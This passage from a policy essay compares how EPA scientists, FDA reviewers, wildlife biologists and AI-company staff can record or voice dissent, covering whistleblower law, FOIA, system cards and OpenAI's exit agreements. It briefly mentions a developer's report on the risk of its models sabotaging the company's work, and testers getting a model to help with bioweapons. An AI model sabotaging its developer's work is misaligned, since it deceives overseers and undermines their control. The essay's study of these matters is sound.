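On paper this favours the employee, but most of the EPA scientists' claims failed. The reports on Irwin, Gallagher and the two unsuccessful scientists cover 24 alleged acts of retaliation. Thirteen passed the first stage, and the inspector general upheld four. Many of the others failed because they did not count as "personnel actions", a legal category that includes ratings, transfers, promotions and pay. Shouting, harsh criticism and rewriting a scientist's findings generally fall outside it.

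Only one of those four actions, Irwin's lower rating, violated the Act, because the Act protected his earlier complaint of harassment. Only the EPA's own Scientific Integrity Policy protected his and Gallagher's scientific objections. When a supervisor violates the Act, the head of the agency must propose a suspension of at least three days, but the inspector general noted that the policy does not make clear whether breaching it alone carries the same penalty.

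An employee can also take a retaliation complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, a separate federal agency that investigates such claims and can seek a remedy from the MSPB. In a termination notice, however, EPA (2025) told one employee that if the Special Counsel closed the complaint, the MSPB would consider only whether the dismissal was retaliation for whistleblowing, not the merits of the dismissal.

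### The 2025 letter of dissent

On June 30, 2025, EPA staff published a "Declaration of Dissent" accusing the agency's leadership of abandoning public health protections and politicising science. It had about 270 signers, including former employees, according to a letter from 22 senators (Office of Senator Van Hollen, 2026). The declaration said that they were signing in their personal capacity. On July 3, the EPA placed about 140 of them on leave and began an investigation.

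The first dismissals came at the end of August. An EPA spokeswoman said that supervisors had decided each case individually and that the declaration contained "inaccurate information designed to mislead the public", according to the Associated Press' *EPA fires employees who publicly criticized agency policies under Trump* (2025). About 100 others received two-week suspensions without pay, the employees' union said in Bloomberg Government's *EPA Suspends Dozens of Employees Who Signed Letter of Dissent* (2025). Federal employees ordinarily cannot appeal a suspension of that length to the MSPB, because it must last more than 14 days.

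Counts of the dismissals vary. The senators counted 20, including seven employees on probation. They also described internal emails in which the EPA's ethics staff found nothing wrong with signing, and cited a news report that an agency personnel lawyer had warned managers of the legal risk. Managers still charged employees with "conduct unbecoming" a federal employee. In one decision, quoted in E&E News' *Zeldin disciplined EPA dissenters after ethics office found no ‘concern’*, the agency told an employee to avoid conduct that could harm morale or "foster disharmony", which almost any public criticism of an employer might do.

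Similar letters at other agencies had much milder consequences. According to PEER, signers at NASA and the National Science Foundation faced no discipline, nor did most signers at the National Institutes of Health. The Federal Emergency Management Agency put more than a dozen signers on paid leave for eight months and then brought them back. All these agencies worked under the same civil service law, so the difference probably came from their managers.

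Government Executive's *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* (2025) reports that six of the dismissed EPA employees appealed to the MSPB in December 2025, alleging First Amendment violations and retaliation for their political beliefs. At the end of June 2026, a year after the declaration, the EPA still stood by the firings and suspensions. Wagner's *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations* (2026) reports that seven other dismissed employees sued for reinstatement in July 2026, arguing that the EPA had singled them out because they had fewer civil service protections. Even if the employees win, they will have spent many months without their jobs.

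In September 2026, their union sued the EPA for ending its contract under a presidential order that removed many federal employees' bargaining rights. The union alleges that managers ended the contract partly to make it easier to discipline the signers (Wagner, 2026, *EPA union sues management over contract termination*).

### Why the signers wrote as private citizens

The First Amendment limits how a government employer can punish staff for what they say, but it gives the least help to people whose job is to object. Richard Ceballos, a deputy prosecutor in Los Angeles, wrote a memorandum warning that police had obtained a search warrant with a misleading statement. He said his superiors then reassigned him and denied him a promotion. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the First Amendment did not protect the memorandum, because he wrote it as part of his official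 duties and not as a citizen.

Under this rule, a toxicologist who warns of birth defects in an assessment has no First Amendment claim if a manager punishes her for it. She may have one if she is punished for signing a public letter on the same subject in her own time, although a court will weigh her interest in speaking against the agency's interest in running its office. The Constitution therefore does not cover an internal safety advocate's most useful statements, and protection for them has to come from a statute or a policy like the EPA's. Employees of private companies cannot use the First Amendment against their employer, because it restricts only the government.

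### Schedule Policy/Career and the "Article II" firings

The second Trump administration has also been narrowing tenure. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets employment rules for the federal government, issued a final rule creating a category called Schedule Policy/Career for career staff whose work it regards as influencing policy. *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that the president moved close to 8,000 positions into the category on June 3. *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (Wagner, 2026) reports that agencies had one week to reclassify the employees, who lost most of their civil service protections and became at-will staff.

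The White House says the change will improve accountability (Hunt, 2026, *Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms*). This argument has some merit, since voters elect a president to change policy and tenured staff can obstruct the changes. But the category could be stretched to cover technical experts whose findings affect policy. Phillips worried about this in 2024, when he told ProPublica that proposed civil service changes could let someone fire him and replace him with a non-scientist.

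Opponents have challenged the rule in court. The case was still under way in late October 2026, when Justice Connection, a network of former Justice Department staff, filed a brief arguing that the rule could eventually reach tens of thousands of employees and allow dismissals for political disloyalty. *OPM’s Schedule P/C Rule Would Undermine Federal Employees’ Constitutional Rights* (Justice Connection, 2026) summarises the group's argument.

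The administration has dismissed some other employees, including immigration judges, on the broader theory that Article II of the Constitution lets the president remove them whatever the civil service statutes require. In June 2026 a full federal appeals court agreed to hear one of these cases, a step such courts reserve for their most important disputes (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In October District Judge Jesse Furman rejected the theory, writing that it would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). In December another judge allowed a dismissed immigration judge's challenge to proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). If the theory prevails, Congress may be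 unable to guarantee tenure to many of the employees who now have it.

### What tenure protected

In the new-chemicals dispute, tenure protected the scientists' salaries. Irwin, Gallagher and Phillips still worked for the EPA when the inspector general vindicated them, after several years of open conflict with their managers. An at-will employee whose supervisors called her a "piranha" might not have lasted long enough to give evidence. Tenure was less help to the signers of the 2025 declaration. It gave some of them a right to appeal after the EPA dismissed them, but the probationary employees had almost no protection.

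Managers could still reassign dissenting staff. Irwin believed he was especially good at predicting a new chemical's toxicity from its structure, but managers moved him to a division that assesses chemicals already on the market. He told ProPublica, "I got put on something I didn't want to do."

The analysis had the least protection because managers could remove a hazard from an assessment without dismissing, demoting or even giving an order to the person who had found it. A finding of retaliation did not restore the hazard to the assessment. In the grazing case, judges saw the specialists' deleted draft because environmental groups could sue. The toxicologists had no comparable group of outsiders who knew which chemicals to ask about. When the reports came out, Gallagher said that she and her colleagues still had no assurance that anyone would fix the problems they had raised.

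## Drug reviewers' published disagreements and a wildlife opinion kept secret

The EPA toxicologists kept their jobs, but people outside the agency rarely saw their findings. By contrast, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell in the United States, must publish its reviewers' work after approving a new drug, including the objections of those it overruled. Biologists at two federal wildlife agencies had no comparable law. In 2013 they drafted opinions concluding that a proposed EPA rule would jeopardize protected species, and in 2021 the Supreme Court let the agencies keep the drafts secret.

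### What the FDA must publish when it approves a drug

For each new drug application, physicians assess the medical evidence, statisticians check whether the trials support the company's claims, and pharmacologists study how the body handles the drug. They make recommendations, and more senior officials decide whether to approve the drug.

Section 916 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (Public Law 110-85) requires the FDA to post the file behind a drug's approval on its website, within 30 days if the drug's active ingredient is new. The file must include a summary review that notes any disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them. A director who disagrees with the summary must write a separate review. The Act also forbids managers to change a scientist's review once it is final. A similar rule at the EPA might have protected Martin Phillips's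 chemical assessment.

Disagreements are fairly common in the FDA's published drug reviews. MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, read all 174 files that the FDA published for new drugs it approved from 2011 to 2015. They found at least one disagreement in 42 of them (24 percent). Most of these 42 files included a dispute about the terms of approval, such as safety warnings or follow-up studies, but in 12 files (7 percent of the total) the dispute was over whether to approve the drug at all. In almost nine out of ten instances, reviewers disagreed with another discipline or with agency leaders rather than with others in their own discipline.

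The FDA required a follow-up study or a safety programme for 11 of the 12 drugs whose approval was in dispute. The dissenters may have won these concessions, but MacGregor and colleagues did not report how often the agency imposed the same conditions when everyone agreed. They also could count only recorded disagreements.

### Aducanumab in 2021

Aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its developers, Biogen and Eisai, tested it in two large trials, and both ended early. According to Endpoints News' *'Biased and misleading'*, one trial failed, and the FDA's clinical review relied mainly on the other, which had a positive result.

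Tristan Massie, an FDA statistician, wrote at the time of a public meeting of outside advisers in November 2020 that there was "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing", according to the regulatory affairs society RAPS. The advisers' verdict on the drug was also strongly negative. The FDA still approved it on June 7, 2021, through an accelerated pathway that requires a further study to confirm that the drug works.

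On June 22 the agency released the first 83 pages of memos. Fox Business' *FDA approved Biogen Alzheimer’s drug despite some staff concerns* noted that such documents usually take longer to appear. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the FDA's drug centre, told her staff that a "fierce public debate" had led her to explain the decision, according to The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper. The blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2021) listed six documents that the FDA had posted by the end of the month, including the full medical, statistical and pharmacology reviews.

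Readers could now see that Massie had recommended against approval. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *FDA Officials Ignored Scientific Concerns When Approving an Alzheimer’s Drug* points out that a more senior official, Sylva Collins, the director of the FDA's Office of Biostatistics, had also opposed approval in an official memo. But the file also helped the managers who had overruled them. The trade publication BioPharma Dive reported that every other office that reviewed the application had concluded that the drug deserved approval, so critics could not fairly claim that Cavazzoni had ignored her whole staff.

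Journalists used the memos at once. In *FDA documents show struggle over approval of new Alzheimer's drug from Biogen*, Reuters' Steenhuysen (2021) described a clear struggle within the agency. Congress also followed up. In April 2022, Cavazzoni and other officials briefed staff of the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees. The committees' staff report (2022) drew on that briefing and on a document that the FDA and Biogen had prepared jointly for the advisers.

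The approval stood, but in July 2021 the FDA narrowed the recommended use to patients with mild disease. In April 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, limited its coverage to patients in clinical trials, and in 2024 Biogen announced that it was giving up the drug. Few patients could afford the drug without insurance, so Medicare's decision limited its use without a court order. It is difficult to say how much the published file contributed, because Massie's objection had been public for seven months before the approval and a failed trial would have worried an insurer in any case.

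The advisory meeting was probably more useful to Massie than the file, because it took place while managers could still change their minds. The drug statute, as published on govinfo, requires the FDA to refer a drug with a new active ingredient to outside advisers before approving it, or to explain in its decision letter why it did not. The 2007 duty to publish the file applies only after approval. It can strengthen a dissenting reviewer's position beforehand only if managers expect the file to embarrass them, and in this case the prospect of publication did not stop them.

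### Joint reviews and rejection letters

The law requires the FDA to publish its reviews, but reviewers might not write separate ones. In 2019 the agency began moving to an integrated review, a single document written by the whole team. *Evaluating integration in collaborative cross-disciplinary FDA new drug reviews* explains that people inside and outside the agency had found the separate reviews repetitive and not focused enough on the main issues. Those complaints are reasonable, since the file can run to hundreds of pages. But a statistician who has to agree on a text with the physicians may have no document in which to record a disagreement. MacGregor and colleagues questioned whether the agency would keep publishing disagreements as the law requires.

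One case suggests the concern is justified. The file for Balversa, a bladder cancer drug, contained a joint review. In October 2019 the consumer group Public Citizen requested the individual reviewers' own documents, which the joint review might have drawn on. The FDA did not respond until the group sued, and then said it had no such records. The reviewers may not have disagreed about Balversa, but if they did, outsiders had no earlier document that would show it.

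The biggest changes since 2025 have concerned drugs that the FDA rejects. The 2007 duty does not cover them, and the agency traditionally would not confirm that a company had applied. It explains a refusal in a complete response letter, which only the company used to see. In July 2025, under Commissioner Marty Makary, the FDA posted more than 200 of these letters, most of them already public because the drugs had later won approval. According to *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (Ulrich and Lurie, 2025), the agency added 89 letters for unapproved drugs in September and promised to publish new letters as it sent them. Ulrich and Lurie considered the legal basis unclear because FDA regulations still restricted disclosure.

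In April 2026 a law firm acting for an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to tighten the policy, and the agency paused it, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. On July 10 the FDA released another 14 letters, and a spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that publication would continue. By November, after Makary had resigned, the agency appeared to have paused the policy again, according to Liu (2026) in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

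The FDA's duty to publish files on certain approved drugs remained in force throughout. FDA Law Blog's *CRLs Today, (Potential) Lawsuits Tomorrow* explains that a statute requires this disclosure, whereas the FDA had chosen to publish the rejection letters. An agency's leaders can stop a voluntary disclosure within weeks but need Congress to end one required by statute. A required disclosure can still become less informative if staff change how they write their reviews.

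### Freedom of information and the cooling-water drafts

When no law requires an agency to publish a document, outsiders can request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The agency must release it unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers internal documents that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit.

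Even a good request may take a long time. Agencies have 20 working days to respond. Ulrich and Lurie report that in fiscal year 2024 the FDA finished only 30 percent of complex requests within that period. It ended the year with almost 4,000 unresolved requests and appeals. In spring 2025 the government eliminated most of the agency's FOIA offices, but later brought back some of the staff.

The wildlife case depended on Exemption 5. Power plants and factories draw in huge volumes of water to cool their equipment, and fish and other animals die in the intakes. In 2011 the EPA proposed a rule on how companies should build and run the intakes. Because the rule might harm protected species, the Endangered Species Act required the EPA to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service.

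These agencies set out their conclusion in a biological opinion. It has much more force than an environmental impact statement. If they find that a plan would jeopardise a species' survival, the agency behind the plan must adopt a safer alternative, drop the plan or obtain a special exemption. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club, Inc* (2021) describes what happened to the staff's work:

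1. In November 2013 the EPA sent the two services a revised version of its rule.
2. In early December staff at both services completed draft opinions. They concluded that the rule was likely to jeopardise some species, and they suggested alternatives.
3. The staff's superiors decided that "more work needed to be done". They did not approve the drafts or send them to the EPA, and they extended the consultation.
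4. In March 2014 the EPA proposed a significantly different rule. The services issued a joint opinion that it would not jeopardise any species, and the EPA adopted the rule the same day.

According to the Sierra Club's legal brief, cited in Yale Journal on Regulation's *A “Draft of a Draft” or a “Charade”*, the services had been ready to send official versions of the drafts, but the EPA asked them not to.

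The Sierra Club, an environmental group, requested records of the consultation. The services handed over thousands of documents but withheld the drafts, citing the deliberative process privilege. This privilege protects documents that staff wrote before a decision ("predecisional") to help the agency form its position ("deliberative"). It is meant to let officials speak frankly, which the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned they are less likely to do if any remark might end up on a front page.

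Two lower courts ruled for the Sierra Club, which argued that the drafts were the services' final position on the 2013 rule and had caused the EPA to change it. The Supreme Court disagreed, 7 to 2. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that a document is final if the agency treats it as its settled view, and that a practical effect on someone else does not make it final. These documents were only "drafts of draft biological opinions" because the staff's superiors had never approved them. An agency that disguises a final decision as a draft would still lose the privilege. Barrett left the lower court to decide whether the services could release any separate parts of the documents.

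Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that a completed draft opinion normally has the same function as a final one, because the other agency learns from the draft that it must change its plan. He cited a count by environmental groups that found the Fish and Wildlife Service had issued only two final opinions finding jeopardy in 6,829 formal consultations between 2008 and 2015. Most of those projects may have been harmless. But if agencies usually revise a plan after seeing a critical draft, the final opinions will record agreement and the public will seldom learn what the biologists first thought.

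The EPA changed its rule after the biologists raised their concerns, and Barrett described this as the process working as it should. The biologists had leverage because a formal finding of jeopardy would have constrained the EPA even if it was never published. But secrecy meant that outsiders could not later compare the 2014 rule with the biologists' alternatives to see whether the EPA had met their objections or whether managers had settled for less.

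### Why drafts may never reach a judge

A lawsuit against the final decision may not reveal such drafts either. Many courts leave deliberative documents out of the administrative record. They reason that a judge should review the reasons an agency gave in public, and that officials' earlier discussions are irrelevant unless there is evidence of bad faith. The D.C. Circuit took this position in *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), as did the Ninth Circuit in *Blue Mountains Biodiversity Project v. Jeffries* (2023). Under these rulings, the agency does not have to list the deliberative documents it leaves out, so a plaintiff may not know that a draft exists.

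This weakens the leverage that environmental analysts gained from the courts. Under the 2023 ruling, the Bureau of Land Management might have left the grazing specialists' deleted draft out of the record, and the judges might never have learned that the bureau's own biologists agreed with the Fish and Wildlife Service.

### Trade secrets at a private company

FOIA applies only to federal agencies, so a journalist cannot use it to obtain an AI developer's evaluators' report on a new model from the company. If the company has given a copy to an agency, the journalist can request it there, but Exemption 4 is likely to protect much of it.

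The company can also use trade secret law against an employee who discloses the report. Under federal law, a trade secret can be almost any business, scientific or technical information that the owner takes reasonable steps to protect and that is valuable because others do not know it. An unpublished evaluation may well qualify, since a competitor could use it to learn what a model can do and how the developer tests it.

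The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives whistleblowers narrow immunity from liability under trade secret law. They can disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in court filings made under seal. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, academics or the public.

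The federal immunity covers only reports of a suspected violation, which seriously limits its use to safety staff. Federal scientists do not face this limit when they report a serious danger under the Whistleblower Protection Act. An AI evaluator who believes that a model could help someone make a pathogen may have seen no violation, and so may not be immune even when speaking confidentially to an official. The immunity also does not prevent the company from dismissing the evaluator.

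### Disagreement in AI developers' model reports

AI developers usually publish a report, often called a system card, with each major model release. It describes the safety tests, gives many of the results and explains why the company considers the model safe enough to release. Some of these reports are as long as an FDA medical review.

System cards differ from the aducanumab file mainly in whose opinions they record. The file showed that the statisticians had opposed approval, that their director agreed with them, and why Cavazzoni overruled them. A system card generally presents the conclusion of the company as a whole, so readers typically cannot tell whether the safety team unanimously supported the release or argued against it and lost.

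There are exceptions. In its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had advised against releasing an early version of the model. Later that year, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, together with a written review by another of its teams. Publishing the review comes closer to the FDA's practice, but Anthropic did so voluntarily and could stop, much as the FDA has stopped and restarted its release of rejection letters. Developers also decide much of what is redacted from outside evaluators' reports and from the disclosures that California's SB 53 requires.

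Drug companies' press releases offer some evidence of how businesses describe criticism of their own products. FDA researchers compared 61 rejection letters with the companies' press releases about them. The letters contained 687 reasons for refusing approval, of which 93, or about 14 percent, appeared in the press releases, according to Life Science Leader. AI developers may be more forthcoming, since many publish unflattering test results, but outsiders can't make the same comparison without access to the developers' internal reviews.

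### Reasons to keep disagreements private

The Supreme Court's argument about candour applies to companies too. An evaluator who expects to see an email quoted in the press may soften it or make the point by phone. A manager who fears publicity may avoid asking for a written opinion. In either case, the company would learn less about its own model, and a regulator or court would have less to examine later.

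The FDA's experience suggests that publication does not stop reviewers from disagreeing in writing. They continued to do so after 2007, when they knew that the public would probably read what they wrote. Breyer made a similar point about the wildlife agencies, whose staff already knew that draft opinions often became public. Some candour may still be lost, since the FDA's files would not include disagreements that nobody recorded, and the move to joint reviews may make unrecorded disagreements more common.

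Security is a stronger reason for secrecy at an AI developer than at the FDA. Publishing a detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon could be dangerous, while a statistician's criticism of a drug trial is of little use to a criminal. AI developers also have a commercial reason for secrecy, because test results may reveal training methods that cost a great deal to develop.

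The FDA may release otherwise confidential records after it redacts trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025). An AI developer could similarly disclose that its biosecurity evaluators had opposed a model's release, and give their reasons in general terms, without publishing the prompts they used. Some objections would be hard to explain without the dangerous details, and for those a confidential report to a regulator would be safer.

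Redaction also takes time. Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb said he did not publish rejection letters because redacting them would have taken too many staff. A developer that releases several models a year would face the same problem more often, and the people best able to judge what is safe to publish may be the evaluators who are already short of time to test the next model.

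## OpenAI's exit agreements: confidentiality and equity

Trade secret law limits what staff at AI developers can disclose, and their contracts can limit it further. Confidentiality agreements forbid employees to reveal a company's private information, and non-disparagement agreements forbid them to criticise the company, sometimes even on the basis of public facts. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to accept both, and told them they might otherwise lose shares they had already earned. The news site Vox exposed the practice. According to IT Brew's (2024) summary of Vox's findings, the ban on criticism lasted for life, and employees had to keep the agreement itself secret.

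### How OpenAI controlled its employees' shares

Employees of technology start-ups often receive much of their pay as equity, meaning shares or similar rights (OpenAI called them units). Equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages. An employee granted $4 million in equity over four years who leaves after two would typically keep $2 million. People in the industry see vested equity much like salary, as something an employer can't take back.

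Vested equity in a private company may be hard to sell. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so employees generally had to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which investors or the company buy shares from staff at a set price. OpenAI decided when to hold these sales and who could take part. In at least two of them, current employees could sell up to $10 million each and former employees only $2 million, according to a CNBC report republished by Newsio (2024). An employee with $10 million in vested units could sell everything in one tender offer before leaving, but would need five afterwards. If OpenAI held one a year, it would have leverage over that person for five years.

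Vox found that OpenAI's legal documents also let the company cut to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. This threatened current employees as well as departing ones, since a safety researcher dismissed after arguing with managers might also lose equity earned over several years.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as AI approached human-level ability. Sayidali and colleagues put his vested equity at nearly $2 million, reportedly about 85 percent of his family's net worth. If he refused to sign the exit agreement and OpenAI carried out its threat to take the equity, the family would have roughly $350,000 left.

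He could not know whether OpenAI would do so, but even a one-in-ten chance of losing $2 million is an expected loss of $200,000. His family would bear the whole loss, while any benefit from his warnings would go mostly to the public.

In two cases that Vox examined, OpenAI gave employees seven days to sign their exit documents and resisted requests for more time to consult a lawyer. When one former employee refused to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI changed its threat and told him he couldn't take part in future tender offers. This would have left him with valuable units and no obvious way to sell them.

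Kokotajlo refused to sign, and Vox published its first report on May 17. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then obtained documents that Altman and other senior executives had signed. Gizmodo noted that these suggested he did know. On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from their non-disparagement terms unless the promise not to criticise was mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

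Press coverage changed OpenAI's policy in six days, without a lawsuit or regulatory action. This was probably easier because reporters had the contracts, which made the evidence unusually clear, and because the terms angered current employees, whom OpenAI needed to keep. OpenAI also gave up fairly little, since it did not have to delay a model or spend more on safety.

The company's confidentiality terms stayed in place. A former employee could now say that OpenAI was reckless, but might still be barred from describing the test results or internal discussions behind that opinion. Some former employees remained cautious even about discussing the exit agreement. One person whom OpenAI had released asked human resources for permission before publicly mentioning that the agreement had existed.

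### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that insiders were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account while government oversight was weak. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws, which focus on illegal activity, did not help much because many of the risks were not yet regulated. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

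The letter asked AI companies to make four promises:

1. They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let staff raise concerns with those bodies and the public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
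4. They would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

Before the letter appeared, OpenAI had largely kept the promise on criticism, apart from the exception for mutual agreements. Later that June, it said current and former employees could take part equally in its annual tender offers. Fortune (2024) reported that in earlier sales OpenAI had penalised former employees who joined competitors. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote into its safety policy that it would not use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

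Both companies have also set up anonymous internal reporting channels, but the signers also wanted staff to be able to reach an independent organisation. California's SB 53 has since restricted contracts that stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic risks. No leading developer appears to have promised to tolerate the publication of confidential information as a last resort.

That last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would decide when the internal process had failed. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, one of the signers, narrowed the disagreement by separating trade secrets from other confidential information. A competitor could use a trade secret to copy a system. But a company's confidentiality terms may also cover internal discussions, or safety measures that give it no competitive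 advantage, and he saw less reason to keep those from the public.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signers for describing a reckless company without offering many details. This is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence, since readers could not check whether OpenAI had ignored a particular warning. But the signers were complaining about confidentiality terms that made giving such details risky.

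### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US investment law. They alleged that the company's agreements had required staff to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities and to give up their right to financial rewards for whistleblowing. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

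The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids hindering anyone from reporting a possible securities law violation to the agency. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report, or threatening to, breaks the rule. A company can therefore violate it even if, like OpenAI, it never carries out a threat.

The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 to settle SEC charges over separation agreements that made departing staff waive whistleblower rewards. A penalty of that size would be minor for OpenAI. The SEC doesn't normally say whether it is investigating a complaint, so outsiders cannot easily tell what became of the one about OpenAI.

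Like the immunity under trade secret law, the rule covers only reports of a suspected violation, in this case of securities law. It therefore does little for a researcher who worries that a model is dangerous but does not suspect a violation.

### Share sales and public offerings since 2024

Many OpenAI employees have become rich while the company remained private. In October 2025 about 600 of them sold $6.6 billion in shares, according to the Chinese technology outlet 36氪 (*还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元*, 2026). About 75 sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the other 525 averaged about $8.3 million. In August 2026 the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported that OpenAI had bought back about $7 billion more in shares from current and former staff (*传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元*, 2026).

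These sales can make dissent easier, because someone with $8 million can afford to lose a job. But only staff who had held their shares for two years could join the 2025 sale, so newer employees got nothing from it. In lacking this financial security, they resemble the EPA's probationary staff, who had almost no job protection.

Rising equity prices also increase what an employee can lose by leaving early. OpenAI's units sold for $210 in a tender offer in late 2024, and HR Grapevine (2025) reported a price of about $430 in October 2025. Units worth $2 million at the earlier price would have been worth about $4.1 million ten months later. 金融界 reported that Anthropic employees sold less stock in early 2026 than investors had offered to buy, possibly because some expected a better price once the company went public.

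Anthropic filed for an initial public offering on October 26 (Anthropic, 2026). A November amendment proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market*, 2026). The sale would raise about $58 billion to $64 billion. OpenAI filed confidentially in June but then considered a delay, CTech reported. By late October, observers expected OpenAI's offering in 2027 (Parekh, *AI: Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, 2026).

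A stock market listing weakens the kind of control OpenAI had in 2024, because employees can eventually sell their shares to anyone on the exchange. They still have to wait for the resale dates, and insider trading law bars them from selling while they know important information that investors don't. A safety evaluator who has just found a serious flaw in an unreleased model may be in that position. Staff can also see from the daily share price how much public criticism might cost them and their colleagues.

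### Protection for employees of public companies

Going public also brings a company under the whistleblower provisions of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. The provisions apply once the registration of the company's shares takes effect. Staff at Google, Meta and Microsoft already have this protection.

The Act forbids a company to punish an employee for reporting what the employee reasonably believes is securities fraud, certain other kinds of fraud, or a breach of SEC rules. It covers reports to a supervisor, a federal agency, or a member of Congress. The protection for reports to a supervisor suits internal safety advocates, who usually complain to a manager first. An employee who wins can get the job back with lost pay, and the company cannot force the dispute into private arbitration. A later law, the Dodd-Frank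 Act, offers larger remedies, including double back pay, but protects only people who have reported to the SEC. It also entitles whistleblowers to 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected in large cases.

Suppose a company tells investors that before releasing any model, it tests whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, and an evaluator learns that managers skipped the test. The law could protect the evaluator for reporting this, because the company may have misled investors about an important risk. If the company had never promised such a test, the evaluator would have a much weaker claim to protection, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

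Full disclosure to investors can therefore narrow the protection. According to Parekh, Anthropic's filing contains 94 pages of risks, and it is hard to accuse a company of hiding something when it has warned of almost everything. Nevertheless, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that the filing played down the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. An employee with evidence for that criticism might have a securities complaint, but would need to identify a misleading statement that mattered to investors.

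### Pay and ethics rules for federal staff

A biologist at the EPA or a statistician at the FDA has much less money at stake. The main federal pay scale was capped at about $195,000 in 2025, and the agencies have no shares to offer. A federal pension vests after five years of service. The government can take it away for a few crimes, such as treason and espionage, but not for criticising an agency.

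Ethics rules also keep federal reviewers from profiting from their decisions. It is a crime for federal employees to take part in a matter that affects their own finances, with exceptions for small holdings. The FDA goes further and bars staff who must file financial disclosures from owning shares in the companies it mainly regulates. A statistician who recommends rejecting a drug therefore does not lose money when the manufacturer's share price falls, whereas evaluators at an AI developer may reduce the value of their own savings by recommending that a model be delayed.

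Equity can also encourage caution, because a disaster could destroy the company and make its shares worthless. But this works best for harms that would quickly and visibly hurt the company. Owning shares gives an evaluator less reason to worry about damage that nobody could trace to a particular model.

Federal agencies use confidentiality agreements, but the law requires those agreements to state that they do not override whistleblower rights. Former officials also face limits on representing others before the government in matters they handled, but these limits do not stop them from criticising the agency.

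### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Coxon worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, not on Anthropic's safety staff. He had spent three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Huamani (2026). On September 8, 2026, he announced his resignation on X, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 115 million views within about a day, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

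Coxon accepted a lesser kind of loss than Kokotajlo had risked. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, and any employee who left that early would have lost them. Kokotajlo had already earned the equity that OpenAI threatened to take. Giving up the shares still made Coxon more credible, and he told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He kept his OpenAI shares, although he had criticised that company too.

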